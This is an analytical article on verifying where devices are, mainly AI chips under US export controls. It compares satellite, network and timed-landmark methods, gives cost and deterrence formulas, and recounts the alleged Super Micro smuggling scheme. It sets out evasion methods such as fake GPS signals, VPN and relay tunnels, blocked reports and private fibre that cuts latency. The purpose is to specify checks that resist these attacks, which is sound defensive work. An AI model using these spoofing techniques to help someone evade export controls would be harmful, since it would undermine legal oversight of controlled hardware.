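# Faking a Device's Location to Defeat Region Locks: What the Attacks Cost and What Location Checks Must Withstand

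## Region locks and the three ways to establish where a device is

A region lock disables or limits a device outside permitted places. Manufacturers use these locks to charge different prices in different markets, or to comply with export law, which bars the sale of certain goods to certain countries. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, for example, the United States restricted exports to China of the processors that train and run large AI models. Yet according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, export officials have no accurate and reliable way to learn where a chip ends up.

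The holder of a device is whoever physically possesses it. The verifier is the party that must be convinced of the device's location, usually a manufacturer or a regulator. Location verification means establishing where a device is in a way the holder cannot easily falsify. Many region locks on the market do not verify location in this sense, though some of them still work well enough.

### Locks on printers, machine tools and AI chips

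Printers are an everyday example of region-locked devices. An HP employee explained on the company's support forum that some printers set themselves during their first setup to accept the cartridges of one country or region. Cartridges sold in another region may look compatible but produce an error message. A customer in the same discussion had bought a printer in the United States that took cartridge 61, but found that shops in Ecuador sold only the 122. Hawks_Eye, also an HP employee, said HP had to perform a "regional reset" before such a printer would work with the new region's ink. Xerox also locks its printers to regions, according to Techdirt's *Your Toner Is No Good Here*.

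A printer of this kind checks the cartridge against the region stored at setup and never measures its own location, so an American printer in Nairobi keeps printing as long as someone ships it American ink. HP loses little by this because the lock protects a sales boundary, and for that purpose the ink's origin is a good enough substitute for the printer's location.

Makers of machine tools had a harder problem, because a customer might resell a computer-controlled mill to a weapons programme. Builders have no control over the resale market (American Machinist, *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*). Marubeni Citizen put motion detectors on machines bound for Asia in 2001 and made them standard on all new machines in April 2007 (American Machinist, *Machine Tools as WMDs*). Yamazaki Mazak, a Japanese builder, announced on 5 December 2007 that it had begun to do the same, to prevent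 resale to countries and businesses barred under American and Japanese export law (IndustryWeek, *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance*, 2007). Moving the machine trips the detector, and the machine will not restart until the owner gets a new code from Mazak (American Machinist, *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*).

As described, the detector registers movement but not location. Moving a machine to a new building therefore triggers the same shutdown as shipping it to Tehran, and Mazak's staff have to judge where it is when the owner asks for the unlock code. Some later machines added a position reading. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes a complaint on a machinists' forum from a man who owned a Mori Seiki mill outright. If he moved it, GPS and gyroscope sensors shut it down until the manufacturer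 sent an unlock code. Techdirt objected that owners could no longer move their own property without the maker's knowledge and consent, and Mazak's American president had conceded that some buyers might be reluctant. The practice has still spread, and DMG MORI, Mori Seiki's successor, says it is expanding the installation of devices meant to prevent use after unauthorised relocation.

Region locks for AI chips are still mostly proposals, but a location check now exists. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026. The providers will use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes as an open-source, read-only program that runs on the customer's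 servers, collects data from the processors and sends them to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Because the program is read-only, it cannot stop a chip in the wrong country from computing. The customer can use the data to show what equipment it has, and where, when it is audited by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* puts the coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre processors and adds that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty.

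### The lock, the check and the report

A specification should separate the check, which supplies a location, from the lock, which acts on it. Perepa and Perepa made this division explicit in a 2005 US patent application. A simple GPS unit writes the computer's present location into a register. When the computer starts, a security routine compares the register with a list of export-restricted places and disables the software's restricted features if it finds a match. The comparison is easy to program. The difficulty is ensuring that the register holds the true location, because the routine acts on a false coordinate exactly as it does on a true one.

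The design also keeps the coordinate inside the device, so no outsider can notice when it is implausible. IAPS notes that a holder could feed false GPS signals to a region-locked chip, and regulators would have no way of knowing that the chip's position was wrong. If the chip instead reports its position to a verifier, the verifier can compare it with the chip's earlier positions and with a registry of where the chip should be. An implausible position, such as the middle of the Pacific, would justify an inspection.

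However, location reporting does not stop violations by itself. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, stress that their mechanisms only detect violations, and that investigators and then prosecutors have to follow up. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also treat location reporting and enforcement as separate mechanisms. Their main example of enforcement is offline licensing, in which a chip performs operations only if it has a cryptographic licence. A regulator could combine the two by issuing licences only for chips with a satisfactory location, which would amount to a region lock with the decision made outside the device.

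Some responses to an odd location reading fall between sending an inspector and disabling the chip. IAPS mentions reducing the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the links that let many chips work on one task, until the owner has explained the reading. It also notes that if the chip itself enforces the lock, it may need a reliable internal clock to measure the time since it last verified its location. Without one, a holder could take the chip offline after a single successful check and run it indefinitely.

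The chip debate focuses much more on location checks than on region locks because of a gap in the law. Export controls assume that someone can detect a diverted chip after the sale but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, they do not provide that ability. A government has little use for a switch that turns off chips it cannot find.

### Reported by the device, inferred from the network, timed by landmarks

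IAPS sorts the methods of locating a device into three families. The accuracy figures below are the paper's own.

| Family | Where the position comes from | Stated accuracy | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by the device | The device computes its own position from satellite signals and sends it to the verifier | about 3 to 100 m | A clear satellite signal at the device |
| Inferred from the surrounding network | Known positions of nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers, or records about an internet address | about 50 to 500 m in most urban areas | Public infrastructure nearby, and usually an extra antenna |
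| Timed by landmarks | Trusted servers at known places time the device's answers | about 10 to 1,000 km | Many secure servers, and a secret key in the device |

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, broadcast timed signals from orbit. A receiver computes its position by comparing the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The verifier receives a coordinate with no evidence that it is true. Ordinary GPS signals are unencrypted, and a software-defined radio, a general-purpose radio that uses software to produce or read signals, can transmit imitations of them. Even an honest holder may have trouble getting a position, because AI chips sit in data centres full of metal and radio interference, where satellite signals arrive poorly or not at all.

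Network methods locate a device using the network around it. A phone company can locate a handset by which towers are in range and how strong their signals are. The figure of 50 to 500 metres applies to this kind of tracking but not to internet addresses, although IAPS groups the two together. An internet address belongs to a network operator, and looking it up may reveal only a city or country. The lookup may also locate the wrong machine, such as a proxy, which is an intermediate computer that passes on traffic so that it appears to come from the proxy's address. A virtual private network (VPN) has the same effect through an encrypted connection, and many firms run one for reasons unrelated to export law.

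In the timed methods the evidence is a delay. A landmark is a trusted server at a known place. In the usual arrangement it sends the device a challenge, the device answers, and the landmark records the round-trip time between sending the one and receiving the other. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres per second, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, which makes 200 kilometres per millisecond. So if T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

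D = 200 × T

If a reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the device must be within 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle, and the device lies where the circles overlap. But internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so the radius of each circle is usually much larger than the true distance, which explains much of the coarseness in the table. IAPS cites recent algorithms with a median error below 10 kilometres, but only where landmarks are numerous and well placed.

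With this formula, a quick answer shows that the device is near the landmark, but a slow answer shows very little, because a bad connection can cause the same delay as distance.

Whether an error of several hundred kilometres matters depends on which countries the check must tell apart. Gdańsk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, Singapore is about 300 from Kuala Lumpur, and Qingdao in China is about 600 from Seoul. A method that is off by 500 kilometres can tell a chip in Canada from one in China, but not a chip in Singapore from one in Malaysia.

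The three families overlap, and they don't cover every method. Phones commonly use assisted GPS, which combines satellite readings with information from cell towers. Short-range tags like those in electronic passports fit none of the three. They can show that a device is within metres of a beacon, but someone must first install the beacon in the data centre and protect it from the people who work there.

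The table's figures describe performance when nobody is cheating. Research on locating remote equipment developed around cloud storage and supply-chain tracking, and IAPS notes that it mostly does not address deliberate deception. A buyer who ranks the families by accuracy will choose GPS, but IAPS rates the timed methods well ahead of the other two at resisting a dishonest holder. This is partly because the landmark's clock can time the exchange and no holder can make an answer arrive sooner than light allows. A holder with money and good network connections can still exploit weaknesses in the timed methods.

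All of this assumes that the answer comes from the right device. Attestation is a device's cryptographic proof of its identity and state, signed with a key held in its hardware, and Avellar and Grunewald report that advanced AI chips already contain the unique keys for it. Attestation proves which chip produced an answer, but not where the chip was at the time. A genuine chip that receives false satellite signals will put a valid signature on a false coordinate.

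### The holder's motive

With a region lock, the person who has a motive to lie about a device's location also controls the hardware, the building, the power supply, the network cable and any antenna the device has. In ordinary satellite navigation, the user wants an accurate position. A ship's captain, for example, has every reason to keep the receiver working, so an attacker must deceive it from outside. Most of the difficulty of verifying a device's location comes from this difference.

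According to IAPS, holders may want to hide smuggling, avoid a remote shutdown, escape taxes on risky uses or avoid scrutiny in general. They range from supervised American companies to foreign intelligence services, and differ greatly in what they will spend and how much they fear discovery. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that, to deceive human inspectors, the conspirators set out non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers in place of equipment already sent to China, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. A serial number on a sticker, much like a GPS coordinate, is reported by the holder. Avellar and Grunewald suggest attestation from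 a powered-on chip as stronger confirmation.

A device's holder can try to defeat a location check by spoofing the report or blocking it. Spoofing means supplying false signals or data so that a device or verifier accepts a wrong location. Sometimes the false location must be a specific one, as when a chip registered in Gdańsk is really in Kaliningrad. In other cases almost any location will do. A company in China with a smuggled chip, for example, may not care where the chip appears to be, as long as it appears to be outside China. Blocking means preventing the device from measuring its position or sending the result. It takes far less skill, since unplugging a cable is enough, and it leaves the verifier no false report to detect.

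The effect of blocking depends on what the lock does when no location arrives. If the lock leaves the device running, blocking defeats it completely. If the lock shuts the device down, blocking gains the holder nothing, but every network failure also stops an honest customer's machines, and a data centre with thousands of chips will object to that. A system that only reports locations can treat missing reports as a reason to investigate, and IAPS counts chips that never report, or that stop reporting, as suspicious. The verifier still has to tolerate some missing reports, because a chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power or network and cannot answer a landmark wherever it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a timed check would therefore miss a diversion during shipping altogether.

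## Naming the claim to be proved and the adversary it must resist

A specification for a location check should begin by stating the claim that the check has to prove. A method that can prove "this chip is not in China" may be unable to prove "this chip is in the data centre where its buyer registered it". The specification also has to name the kind of holder who will try to falsify the result, because a check that stops a supervised company from faking a chip's location may do nothing to slow an intelligence service.

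### Four claims about location

No method returns a perfect point. It returns a region, meaning all the places where the device could be, given the evidence. The edges of the region decide which claims the verifier can accept:

- "Not in country X": no part of the region lies in X.
- "In country Y": the whole region lies in Y.
- "At this address": the whole region lies within the site.
- "Not moved since installation": a measurement today matches one from the day of installation. The verifier needs no region.

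Export controls mostly require showing that a device is not in country X, so large location errors are acceptable when X is far away. In the IAPS formulation, the distance from a place to the nearest restricted location must exceed D, the greatest distance that the timing allows. A single accuracy figure for all customers will therefore be stricter than necessary in Brazil or too loose in Vietnam, which borders China. If the area that the timing allows overlaps X, the verifier knows only that the device might be there. The specification must define the response to this outcome, which IAPS treats as grounds for investigation.

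"In country Y" is a stronger claim, and it is easy to weaken by accident. IAPS discusses work by Gondree and Peterson, who in 2013 judged their timed method safe from holders who delay their answers. Their method required only that the claimed location fall inside the region, which shows only that the device could be in Y. If the region covered both Gdańsk and Kaliningrad, a holder could register a chip in Gdańsk, run it in Kaliningrad, and still pass.

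To check the claim "at this address", the verifier needs a region the size of a building or campus and a reliable list of what should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors cannot confirm that the right chips are present without a record of which chips those are. BIS's licence applications and export filings show what exporters have shipped over time, not what a site holds now. Operators in BIS's Data Center Validated End User programme already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Finer location can also help find undeclared clusters (large groups of chips that work together), which no address list covers. IAPS estimates that this takes a resolution of a few kilometres, and adds that such detail raises privacy and confidentiality problems for honest customers.

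A check of the claim "not moved since installation" can be very sensitive without producing a coordinate, as with Mazak's motion detectors. For chips, IAPS suggests recording the usual response time to a landmark and treating a sudden change as a sign of movement, although new cabling or a change in internet routing would look the same. If a smuggler diverts a chip before anyone switches it on, the chip will first run in the wrong country and may never move again, so a verifier who relies on this claim needs one trustworthy location at installation.

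Each claim also needs a date and a number of devices. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick chips at random by serial number and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or similar office. A chip that arrives in time was in the country, or within a short courier trip of it, when the request went out. The result covers only the chips in the sample, but a sample can support a claim about a whole stock. If a customer has diverted a share f of a large holding, the chance that k random requests hit at least one missing chip is

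1 − (1 − f)^k

If a customer has diverted a tenth of its chips, 22 requests to randomly chosen chips have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one diverted chip. Testing the claim that a customer has not diverted a tenth of its chips is often more practical than testing a claim about every chip, and IAPS expects regulators to prefer monitoring chips in groups to monitoring them individually.

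### Three levels of adversary

The most common way of classifying holders in this debate comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The report covers control mechanisms built into AI chips in general. As is usual in computer security, CNAS calls anyone who tries to get around such a mechanism an adversary, whether a company dodging a regulation or a hostile state. IAPS applied the classification's three levels to location checks and summarised them as follows.

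| Level | Resources and attitude to discovery | Protection needed | Example use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Low resources; strongly prefers to avoid discovery | Basic security measures | Domestic regulation |
| Covertly adversarial | Moderate to high resources; prefers to avoid discovery | Exceptionally secure software or hardware, or both | Export controls on large international companies |
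| Openly adversarial | High resources; does not mind discovery | Provably secure software or hardware, or both | Harder export-control cases and treaty verification, where other deterrence fails |

IAPS gives American technology companies as an example of the minimal level. It classes as covert adversaries international shell companies and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, such as Huawei and the Russian internet company VK. It classes rogue states and their intelligence agencies as open adversaries.

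The protection column rises steeply because the verifier can no longer count on factors outside the method to discourage or prevent cheating. A minimally adversarial company fears punishment, gains little from cheating and does not employ people who can break a location protocol, so IAPS thinks an accurate but insecure method will probably do. Against a covert adversary the method itself has to be secure, and CNAS warns that the security features on commercial chips typically do not anticipate a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

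### What an attack costs

A single price for an attack is nearly always misleading. IAPS cites a demonstration of false GPS signals that cost its researchers about $200, which almost certainly excludes their own time. To compare attacks, a defender should split the price into parts and ask what makes each part increase.

| Part | What it covers | What it grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Finding a method and making it reliable | The number of different checks to defeat |
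| Equipment per site | Hardware that deceives every device in one building | The number of buildings |
| Cost per device | Work on each individual chip | The number of chips |
| Running cost | Rented lines, staff, repairs after the check changes | Time |
| Skill | Specialists whom the holder must find and trust | The difficulty of the attack |
| Risk of discovery | The chance of exposure and the loss that follows | The number of checks, inspections and people who know |

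The first four parts add up to a sum of money. Take a holder with n devices at s sites who keeps up the deception for m months. If F is the development cost, E the equipment for one site, U the work on one device and R the monthly running cost, the total is

C = F + sE + nU + mR

Dividing by n gives the cost per device, U + (F + sE + mR)/n. For a holder with one large site, every term except U shrinks as n grows. One possible running cost is the rent on a private strand of optical fibre between Kaliningrad and Gdańsk, which would make a chip's answers arrive sooner than over the public internet. IAPS estimates this rent at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. At the top of that range, a year's rent is about $1.4 million. That is $140 per chip for a smuggler with 10,000 chips, but $140,000 per chip for one with 10, which is too much to be worthwhile.

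A location check is therefore weak against the holders who matter most if they can defeat it once for a whole building, and much stronger if they must work on every chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same point about physical attacks. Even a state with a specialised laboratory could not plausibly afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time.

IAPS calls its fibre prices gross estimates and notes that many likely adversaries already have such lines, so their added cost is negligible. The formula should therefore use the attack's cost to the particular holder. Published research also lowers that cost, because a holder who copies a known method avoids much of F.

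Skill has a separate row because money does not always buy it. A holder who needs specialists has to recruit them, and each recruit is another person who can report the scheme.

### When cheating does not pay

These costs lead to a rough condition for deterrence. It is a simplification that does not come from IAPS or CNAS. A holder has no financial reason to cheat if

G < C + pL

where G is the gain from a false location, C the cost of the attack, p the chance of discovery and L the loss that discovery brings. Herley makes the assumption behind it in a neighbouring field. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes criminals who prey on internet users as people with finite gains and real costs who must expect a profit. He keeps the traditional aim of stopping every possible attack for high-assurance settings.

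G is the advantage over the holder's best lawful alternative. For a company that could get a licence, that alternative is the licensed chip, and G may be little more than the paperwork saved. A company in China that cannot buy the chip may have only slower domestic hardware, so its G is much larger. G also grows with time, because the holder keeps using or selling the hardware until someone stops it. Detecting a diverted chip within a week therefore does little to reduce G if the authorities take two years to act.

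The chance p is the product of the chances that the check flags the device, that someone follows up, and that the follow-up finds proof. If each happens half the time, p is one in eight. Staffing at the regulator can therefore matter as much as the quality of the check. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald expect a resource shortfall to remain even if Congress grants it.

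Repeated checks raise p. If a deception has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each check, and the failures are independent, weekly checks have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^52) of exposing it within a year, and daily checks about 97 per cent. IAPS uses similar reasoning when it predicts that covert adversaries will struggle to keep their reported locations plausible all the time. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a deception that exploits a permanent flaw in the check may succeed every time, and repeating the check would then not help to expose it.

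An open adversary removes the last term. Suppose, with invented figures, that a false location is worth $5 million and the attack costs $200,000. A company that has a 10 per cent chance of discovery and would lose $60 million in fines and contracts faces an expected loss of $6 million, so it should comply. A state agency that would lose nothing faces an expected loss of zero, even if discovery is certain. As L approaches zero the condition becomes

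G < C

and only the difficulty of the attack protects the lock. This is why the table asks for provable security at that level.

L is seldom exactly zero, however. IAPS argues that a location check would affect even adversaries who are indifferent to exposure, because regulators could close the smuggling networks that supply them or deny operating licences to the chips. A verifier that can only publish a finding has almost no leverage over an open adversary, but one that can switch off a chip has some, because a holder who doesn't mind embarrassment can still mind losing the hardware.

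The condition also separates two kinds of hardware protection that CNAS describes. Tamper-evident hardware keeps a permanent trace of any attempt to alter it, so it raises p but requires occasional inspections to find the trace. Tamper-proof hardware is meant to withstand the attempt, so it raises C and reduces the need for inspections. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years, and it suggests starting with tamper evidence.

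### The Super Micro case

The Super Micro prosecution shows covert behaviour in detail, although it involved no electronic location check. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. According to Scannell's CNN report, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026), prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia placed the orders for servers containing Nvidia chips to hide their real destination, and that a logistics firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

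The defendants allegedly had to satisfy both the manufacturer's auditors, who were checking that the Southeast Asian company complied with export law, and inspectors from the US Commerce Department. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled a rented warehouse with non-working servers, and that Sun gave photographs and videos of them to an auditor who was away from the site, enjoying entertainment the company had paid for. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, prosecutors say Sun and another broker staged thousands of dummy servers for the Commerce Department's inspection and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

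AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that, in one of the three cases, Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, fraud against the United States and obstruction of justice. His plea does not establish every detail that prosecutors have described or settle the case against the others. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, and Chang is a fugitive. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

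If the allegations are true, the conspirators fit the covert level well. They spent freely and worked hard to avoid notice, but they spent little compared with what they stood to gain. Prosecutors put the Southeast Asian company's purchases at about $2.5 billion, and The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that the company accounted for one in every 20 dollars Super Micro earned from 2024 to 2025. From late April to mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. At an assumed margin of 5 per cent, the organisers would have made about $25 million in those few weeks. Mock servers, a warehouse and entertainment for an auditor must have cost far less, and so would a rented fibre line.

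Any deterrence therefore had to come from pL, and L was large on paper. The export-control count carries up to 20 years in prison, and Super Micro's shares lost a third of their value the day after the news, according to Jacobs in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. Yet prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, more than two years before the arrests. The loss also falls unevenly, because the court cannot reach Chang for now and the three defendants include none of the customers in China who allegedly received the servers.

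Jacobs reports Nvidia's argument that diverted servers are often short-lived because they get no official support or software updates. That would make G smaller, since smuggled hardware would be worth less than licensed hardware, but the volume of the alleged orders suggests that buyers wanted it anyway.

The case also shows a gap in the classification, which describes the holder but not the verifier. The verifier is often the manufacturer, and here two of the three defendants held posts at the manufacturer, one of them on its board. A location check that reported only to the company might have reported to people with a reason to ignore it. The specification should identify who besides the manufacturer receives the results.

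### Where the three levels fit badly

A verifier has to choose an adversary level before seeing how the holder behaves, with little to go on except reputation and nationality. By those standards, Super Micro, an American server builder with a compliance programme, would have looked minimally adversarial, the level for which IAPS gives American technology companies as its example. The charges concern individuals who allegedly deceived the company's auditors. An organisation may fear discovery and still employ people willing to risk it. It would be safer to set the level by what anyone in the chain of custody could gain from a false location.

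An actor's level can also change with how much it stands to gain. A cloud company with eight controlled chips has no reason to hire specialists, but the same company with 8,000 might gain several million dollars by hiring them in a year when chips are scarce. A specification should therefore assign the level to a holder and a quantity together, and review it when either changes.

Firms with state support are harder to assign to a level. IAPS puts companies like Huawei at the covert level, but a government can lend such a firm engineers and private lines, which lowers C, and shelter its staff from foreign courts, which lowers L. Past punishment has a similar effect. In 2019 the United States added Huawei to its Entity List, which names parties that need a special licence to receive American goods. A firm on that list has less to lose from another violation than one that can still buy freely.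 It may become less cautious while its resources grow, and so move towards the open level without ever deciding to become a rogue actor.

These problems stem from a simplification in the scheme, which combines a holder's resources and its fear of discovery into a single level and assumes that they rise together. *Cost of Attack*, a slide from a USENIX computing conference, lists indifference to detection as one of several ingredients of an attack and states that a surplus of one reduces the need for the others. No row of the table describes a small dealer in a country that does not extradite, who has little money and no fear of exposure. He cannot break strong cryptography, but he can unplug a chip and ignore the letters that follow, so a check that treats silence as a minor irregularity would let him through.

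*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts attackers differently, by what they can do to a chip. The lowest tier is commercial actors, who mostly look for flaws in firmware or licence software. The next is well-resourced groups outside government, which can mount physical attacks on selected chips with equipment they can buy. The top tier is states with semiconductor laboratories. They could mount the deepest attacks on individual chips, but the paper treats a compromised supply chain as the more serious danger because a flaw inserted during design or manufacture would reach a whole production run. This scale is more useful to engineers, who need to know which attacks to test for, but less useful for setting penalties because it leaves out the fear of discovery.

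The two scales differ most on states. The paper requires that circumvention cost commercial actors and non-state groups more than compliance would, but for states it requires only that an attack leave evidence an inspector can find. This standard comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which looks for signs of tampering at nuclear sites. In the CNAS scheme, it counts as protection against a covert adversary. It suits a state that has signed a treaty and would face consequences for breaking it. A state that never signed and is running smuggled chips on its own territory loses little if an inspector finds the evidence, and it may not admit inspectors at all.

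## Checks that read the internet address, Wi-Fi or mobile network

A device that reports over the internet supplies an address with every message, so the cheapest location check needs no new hardware and a chip maker could start using it immediately. The verifier looks up the address in a database, which gives a country and usually a city. However, the address belongs to the device's internet connection, which the holder chooses, so the result may not match the device's actual location.

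### How an address becomes a place

An internet address doesn't contain a location, so someone has to record one. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority gives large blocks of addresses to five regional registries, which divide them among network operators and companies in their part of the world. Each registry publishes who holds each block, usually with the holder's postal address. But Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser (2026) point out in *WHEREIS* that a company in the Americas might get its addresses from the European registry and use them in an Asian data centre. An employee of one registry told them that the registry checks applicants before handing out a block but has no regular procedure for checking afterwards.

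Beverly and colleagues measured where registered blocks of internet addresses were in use and found more than 98 per cent consistent with their registration. This offers limited reassurance for export controls, because the measurement distinguished only between the registries' regions, and China, Singapore and Malaysia are all in the Asia-Pacific one. A block that a company moved from Singapore to Shanghai would still count as consistent.

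Commercial databases, from companies such as MaxMind and IP2Location, try to be more precise by adding customer corrections and routing clues, such as place codes in router names, to the registration records. These clues can mislead. *Through the Looking Glass* (Leung and Gasser, 2026) describes a router whose name contains "mct", the airport code for Muscat, Oman, but timing measurements place the router in North America.

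Network operators also publish files, called geofeeds, listing where their addresses are. *Geoflaw* (Gasser and Beverly, 2026) counted more than 5,000 of these files in November 2026, covering 1.6 million address blocks. One block appears as Sydney in one file and as Singapore in another, and the first file also has a garbled entry for it that probably means Hong Kong. The geofeed standard lets operators sign the files cryptographically, but none of them carried a signature. Signing would help only a little, because a signature shows who wrote an entry but not whether it is true.

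This matters more for AI chips than for most things located by address. Someone evading a streaming restriction has the address their internet provider assigns, but a company with thousands of chips may well hold its own address blocks. It could register a block to an office in Malaysia, publish a file that places the addresses in Kuala Lumpur, and run the machines in Shenzhen. Any database that relied on these declarations would repeat the false location. Databases must check what operators declare because fraud "exists at scale", according to IPinfo's *IP Geolocation and Geofeeds*. IPinfo sells address data that it has checked, so it gains from that conclusion, but the registries' lack of follow-up also supports it.

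Even a perfect database would locate only the point where traffic enters the public internet. If a chip in Shenzhen sends its reports through an encrypted tunnel to an office in Penang, the verifier sees the Penang address. Mobile operators unintentionally create the same problem by routing many subscribers' traffic through shared gateways, which may be far from the subscribers.

### How often the databases are right

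Recent tests of these databases' accuracy gave different results, mainly because they covered different kinds of connection. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. Most came from schools, and the rest from small measuring devices that volunteers host. All four databases named the wrong country less than 1 per cent of the time.

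The estimates were much less accurate when measured by distance, with a median error of 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks, depending on the database, and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile ones. In Asia, 53 to 61 per cent of the estimates were off by more than 100 kilometres, compared with 9 to 20 per cent in Europe. Nabi and colleagues attribute much of this error to databases assigning one location to a whole range of addresses, since about 70 per cent of the mobile ranges they examined spanned more than 100 kilometres. MaxMind supplies an accuracy radius with each estimate, but just over half of the true locations fell outside it, so a verifier should not assume the device is within that radius.

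The low rate of wrong countries applies only to connections that don't disguise their location. The researchers removed any address that appeared in more than one place, because it probably belonged to a VPN or shared gateway. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded the cases a smuggler would create.

AI chips sit in data centres, so results for schools may not apply to them. Leung and Gasser tested databases on a closer match, the "looking glass" servers that network operators run so that outsiders can test their connections. For the older type of address (IPv4), three rival companies' databases gave the right country only 56 to 65 per cent of the time, while IPinfo's did so 96 per cent of the time. Both researchers work for IPinfo, and they discarded servers whose stated location contradicted IPinfo's own timing measurements, so the test set depended partly on IPinfo's data.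 The comparison is therefore a poor basis for ranking vendors, but it still suggests that a database which places nearly every school in the right country may do far worse with servers.

### VPNs, proxies and borrowed household addresses

A VPN or proxy defeats an address check because the database returns the location of the VPN or proxy server instead of the user's device. Some proxy services rent out thousands of ordinary people's home connections and route the user's traffic through them. ShieldLabs' *How to detect geolocation spoofing and prevent fraud* calls these residential proxies the hardest to detect from the address alone, because they look like any other household and never appear on lists of VPN servers in data centres.

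An AI chip that connected from a household internet address would look odd. A relay server rented near the chip's supposed location would be more plausible. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by GeoComply, which sells location checks, and the advocacy group American Security Fund, describes using such a relay as a common form of location spoofing. A private relay has no other customers, so it is less likely than a commercial VPN to appear on lists of known VPN and proxy addresses.

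These attacks cost very little. In the formula C = F + sE + nU + mR, the development cost F is close to zero because companies already sell the necessary services to the general public. U, the work on each device, is also close to zero because one tunnel can carry the reports of a whole building. Most of the cost is R, the monthly fee for the service. Having 10,000 chips instead of ten hardly changes the total, and the holder needs no specialist who might later reveal the attack.

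### Where the proxy servers really are

Proxy sellers often misstate where their servers are. Zachary Weinberg, a graduate researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, noticed this when he used a VPN advertised as being in Saudi Arabia and could still open gambling sites that the country blocks. The servers were in Germany, according to the university. He and his co-authors then tested 2,269 servers from seven services that together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories.

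Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, worked out the region where each proxy server could be by timing messages sent through it to machines in known places. They called the server's advertised country false if the region included no part of that country, credible if the whole region lay inside it, and uncertain if the region covered that country and others. After lists of known data centres and network records settled 353 of the uncertain cases, 989 claims were credible, 642 uncertain and 638 false. In 401 of the false cases, the server was not on the advertised continent. Most of the misplaced servers were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable.

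The most important result for a location check is that all five databases Weinberg and colleagues consulted matched the sellers' claims more often than the timing did. For one service, timing could confirm the advertised country of only 27 per cent of the servers, while three of the databases matched the seller's claims for 99 per cent. IPinfo's database, one of the five, matched between 79 and 100 per cent of the claims for six of the seven services. The researchers suspected that sellers had influenced the databases, for example through the names they gave their routers, but said they had no hard evidence.

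Later counts vary with the sample and the strictness of the test. *ICLab* (2019), a censorship-monitoring project, could confirm the advertised location in only 55 of 216 countries, using a deliberately cautious rule that probably rejected some genuine servers. *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (2021) found that one NordVPN server in each of 49 countries appeared genuine, but its test was lenient. It accepted round trips of up to 15 milliseconds between the server and probes in the claimed country, which allows a distance of 1,500 kilometres. Most took less than 5 milliseconds, but even that allows 500 kilometres, enough to reach a neighbouring country in much of the world.

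IPinfo ran a much larger test in 2025, on about 150,000 exit addresses from 20 VPN services. Dowling, Martins and Donnini, in *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, report that 17 of the services sent some traffic out through a country other than the one advertised. Five services offered a location in the Bahamas, but their "Bahamas" traffic left from the United States. NordVPN's "Bahamas" server answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, so it was within 27 kilometres of the probe. Widely used databases put roughly 8,000 of the addresses in the wrong country. In a smaller sample, *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) found 48 of 221 VPN exits outside the claimed country in one experiment and 15 of 118 in another. It relied partly on IPinfo's data, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

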